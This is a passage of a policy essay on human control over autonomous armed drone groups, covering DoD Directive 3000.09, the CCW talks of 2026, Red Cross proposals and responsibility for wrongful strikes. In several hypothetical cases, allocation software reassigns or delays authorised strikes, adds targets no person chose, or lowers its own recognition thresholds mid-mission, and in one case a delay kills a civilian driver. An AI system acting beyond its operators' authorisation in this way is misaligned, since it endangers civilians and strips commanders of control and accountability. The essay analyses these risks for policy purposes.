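If two identical drones swap trucks, nothing important changes, but the drones at Camp Blanding were of three types. If one type does more damage around the target than another, a swap could make the harm to civilians differ from what the operator weighed. The allocator would need a constraint limiting each target to the types of drone the operator considered for it.

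If one drone fails, two are left for three trucks, and the allocator has to choose which truck to leave alone. This doesn't lead to an unauthorised attack, but it sets a priority that the commander may have had a strong view about. It is much worse if a truck drives off and a similar vehicle takes its place. Permission to attack the original truck doesn't cover the second vehicle, even if the software scores the two alike, so the task should end at that point.

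Delay is harder to notice because the target, the drone and the permission all stay the same. The allocator may hold back one drone so that three strikes coincide, or because another task has priority. Suppose civilian cars use the road at random, one every ten minutes on average. The chance that at least one arrives within a delay of t minutes is:

1 − e^(−t/10)

That is 3% for 20 seconds and 39% for five minutes. An operator's sound judgement at 4.10 that a road is empty is much weaker by 4.15. The law of war also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. They can do that only if someone is still watching and the drone can still receive an order to stop.

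An operator's permission can widen even when the plan stays the same. The Swarm Forge invitation called for "in-field learning" that adjusts confidence thresholds and types of target during a mission. If the operator approved attacks on vehicles that the software identified with at least 95% confidence, and the threshold then dropped to 80%, the same permission would also cover less certain identifications.

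A sensible record of the authorisation would therefore list the three trucks, the permitted types of drone, the latest time, the recognition settings and the condition that the road is empty. The allocator could rearrange the drones within those terms, and the permission would lapse if any of them was no longer met. The drawback is that an enemy could stop the attack by jamming the link. A commander who removes the final check to avoid this should at least recognise that the operator's agreement at 4.10 is then the last human decision.

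### Combat use in Ukraine

Ukrainian units have used a similar division of work in combat. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes small groups of drones that run on software from Swarmer, a US-based startup. A human operator decides on lethal force, and the drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when. "You set the target and they do the rest," said an officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times.

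By this account, a person authorises the attack and the software chooses which drone carries it out and when. The account doesn't mention a second human decision just before the strike, but it is one officer's short description and may omit one. In the Ukrainian cargo system, by contrast, an operator takes manual control for the final minutes.

People can also decide where software may attack and let it choose the target. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its target this way, using a map people had drawn. "A human decides" would fairly describe both this system and one in which a person picks the target, although here the person picks only the place.

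### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on these questions is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American officials have explained at the UN that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The directive therefore doesn't require a person to confirm each strike, or even to choose each target.

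The directive sorts weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Once activated, an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", in the 2012 wording quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though it may track and rank those targets and time the shot.

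The drones at Camp Blanding worked as semi-autonomous weapons if Auterion's account is right, because the operator selected the tanks. If the leader drone selected the tanks and nobody intervened, the drones worked as autonomous weapons, though the explosions would have looked the same to an observer on the range.

The category determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Among other things, they check that it can complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, and that it otherwise stops or asks for more input. The main exemptions from this senior review are:

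- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if they target only objects
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A law that AGORA summarises requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give the reason and expected duration.

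The directive sets up a procedure and bans very little. When the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, the official in charge of the policy told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The public can't easily judge how well the procedure works. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

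Software that can change its own role is hard to classify as semi-autonomous or fully autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A commander could then remove the human choice of target by issuing a new order, without any new engineering. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets "substantially differ" from what officials approved. It is hard to tell when software that adjusts its own thresholds during a mission has changed enough to need a new review.

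#### The version in force

The January 2023 version of the directive is probably still in force in December 2026. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Just Security still described the update as pending in July, and no new text seems to have been announced since.

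Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a hurried revision could do harm. In a letter to the defense secretary, he asked what would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators (Gallego, 2026). A Senate bill would put some of the existing protection into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would bar the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define that judgement.

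Suppliers have also tried to set limits. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of a system the armed forces depend on. Under that policy, the limits on an armed drone group would have to come from the law, the directive and commanders.

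#### Groups of drones

The 2023 directive has no separate rules for groups of drones. Its definitions apply to a "weapon system", which could mean each drone or the whole group together with the allocator. The difference matters if six semi-autonomous drones take orders from an allocator that can add targets by itself. Each drone attacks only the targets it is ordered to attack, but no person has selected the ones the allocator added.

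CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but it could also cover a good deal of ordinary planning software, so regulators would have to distinguish software that divides up targets a person has chosen from software that chooses the targets.

### Proposals for international rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed new binding rules in 2021. It is concerned about weapons that a person activates without choosing, or even knowing, the specific target and the exact time and place of the strike. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limiting the types of target and the duration,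 area and scale of use, and allowing them to operate only where there are no civilians. A person would also have to supervise them and be able to step in and switch them off.

Many governments want a broadly similar treaty. During the UN review conference of November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These states usually argue that life-and-death decisions need "meaningful human control", and that general principles written for human soldiers leave too much open when software selects the target. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site, 42 states called for such control in a joint statement in September 2025.

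The United States and Russia consider existing law sufficient. It already requires every attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm and take precautions, whatever the weapon. The United States has preferred national reviews and voluntary standards, and has argued that autonomy can protect civilians by making attacks more precise. Russia has objected to "meaningful human control" as a political notion with no basis in law.

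Governments also use similar-sounding terms for different standards. The Cove quotes "appropriate human oversight" from one British policy document and "meaningful human control" from another, while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies whether a person who authorises a strike must confirm it five minutes later.

#### After the November 2026 review conference

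The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. The review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November, ran into the following morning and did not agree to open treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States.

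The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026), experts will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding. The experts' previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument, so the new wording is a small step forward. Løvold stresses that the instrument has no clear content or settled legal status, and that the decision to make it binding could be delayed further.

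States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would probably have clearer rules, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

### Testing "meaningful human control" on a group

Limits on where, when and what a group of drones can attack may constrain it more than requiring a person to approve every attack, even though approval looks like the strictest form of human control. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that recognition software wrongly proposes 1% of the civilian vehicles it examines as targets. A hurried operator catches half of these mistakes, and a careful one catches 95%. About 1,000 civilian vehicles cross a district in a day, but only ten use one of its roads in the hour before dawn.

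| Control | Civilian vehicles examined | Expected wrongful attacks | Risk to each vehicle examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district, hurried approval | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Whole district, careful approval | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.05% |
| One road for one hour, no approval | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| One road for one hour, hurried approval | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| One road for one hour, tanks only, no approval | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

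The last row assumes that the software mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks only a tenth as often as it mistakes them for military vehicles of any kind.

In this example, limits on area and time prevent far more wrongful attacks than hurried approval does, and more than even careful approval does, because they expose fewer people. But a driver on the road during that hour is at greater risk than under either kind of approval, because nobody looks before the drone attacks. A limit on the type of target, by contrast, also lowers the risk to each driver. The example leaves out how many military vehicles each arrangement would miss, which a commander would want to know.

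Unlike a single drone, a group also needs a limit on the number of attacks. One small attack drone can usually strike only once, but 60 drones inside the same boundary can strike 60 times before anyone notices a mistake. The Red Cross's limit on scale would address this, for example by allowing at most five attacks. If the radio network splits, though, each half might allow five attacks of its own. Giving the five permissions to particular drones before take-off would keep the total at five whatever happened to the network, but the allocator would have less flexibility.

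#### Judgement about particular people

Critics of this approach reply that a boundary on a map cannot show whether someone inside it is surrendering. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are protected by law wherever they are. A crew climbing out of a tank with their hands raised is therefore protected, even though the vehicle is still a tank. An ambulance may also take a road that was empty every other morning. Someone has to judge these circumstances as they arise, because a rule written the previous evening can cover only the ones its author thought of.

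One answer is to keep autonomous weapons away from such cases. The Red Cross proposes to do this by banning their use against people and restricting them to places without civilians. This works fairly well for a weapon that intercepts missiles over the open sea, but less well in the valley, where the absence of civilians is only a prediction and the tank crew can still surrender.

Defenders of limits also compare drones with artillery. Artillery crews often can't see the people they fire at, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two of the decision to fire, at a place somebody chose. When a drone searches for an hour, much more time passes between the human decision and its effect, and there are many more possible targets.

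The most practical reply is that hurried approval involves little of this judgement anyway. The Patriot cases and the work on automation bias show how easily a crew can accept a wrong classification. If the software proposes 60 targets an hour across a district, an operator has at most a minute for each. If limits on area and type cut that to six, the operator has ten minutes for each, enough to watch a vehicle and ask someone else about it. Limits can therefore make approval more meaningful. It seems right to require both limits and approval for any attack that might kill people. For a missile interceptor with seconds to act, limits and the ability to switch it off may have to be enough.

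In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. It must also be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it. An allocator that continues an attack after a civilian car arrives fails the first condition, even if a human approved the attack. A system can fail the second condition when several people each made a small part of the decision.

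### Responsibility for the outcome

Suppose a commander permits attacks on military vehicles in a valley before 5 a.m. At 4.10 the operator correctly identifies an army truck on an empty road and authorises an attack. The allocation software reassigns the task to another drone and delays it by five minutes so that three strikes coincide. A civilian car arrives at 4.14, and the strike kills its driver.

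Each person involved in the driver's death can point to someone else. The commander relied on the operator to check the road, and the operator did. The engineers built an allocator that improved the plan according to the formula they were given. In his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it may be unfair to hold programmers or commanders responsible for an autonomous weapon's decisions, and pointless to hold the machine responsible. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. The valley case is less extreme because a human chose the target, but nobody deliberately chose the delay that killed the driver.

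Existing rules only partly settle who is responsible for a mistaken strike. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, even when software sets the time of the strike, but that does not identify the person who made the mistake. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to act. This doctrine is hard to apply to software, which cannot commit a crime in this sense. A court could more easily ask whether the commander and the operator each took proper precautions.

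NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so task-allocation software cannot be part of it. But its accountability clause covers free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, not strikes. Directive 3000.09 is more useful because it requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply" has the same aim.

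These rules would be easier to apply if somebody had accepted responsibility for each setting beforehand:

| What contributed to the death | Who could have prevented it | What an investigator would need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for the whole valley until 5 a.m. | The commander | Whether the commander knew that civilians used the road |
| Authorisation with no expiry time | The operator, if the screen offered one | Whether training and the screen made the risk of delay clear |
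| A delay of five minutes to make the strikes coincide | Whoever approved the allocator's settings | Whether anyone had tested how delay affects civilian risk |
| No check at the moment of the strike | The commander, or whoever bought the system without one | Whether a check was possible and who decided to omit it |

Besides the operator's approval, the log should record the reassignment, the delay, the formula that caused it and the name of the officer who accepted that formula for armed missions. If it holds only "operator authorised attack, 4.10", the investigation will probably blame the operator, who made the most careful decision. The allocator should not be able to impose a five-minute delay if no officer would sign for one.
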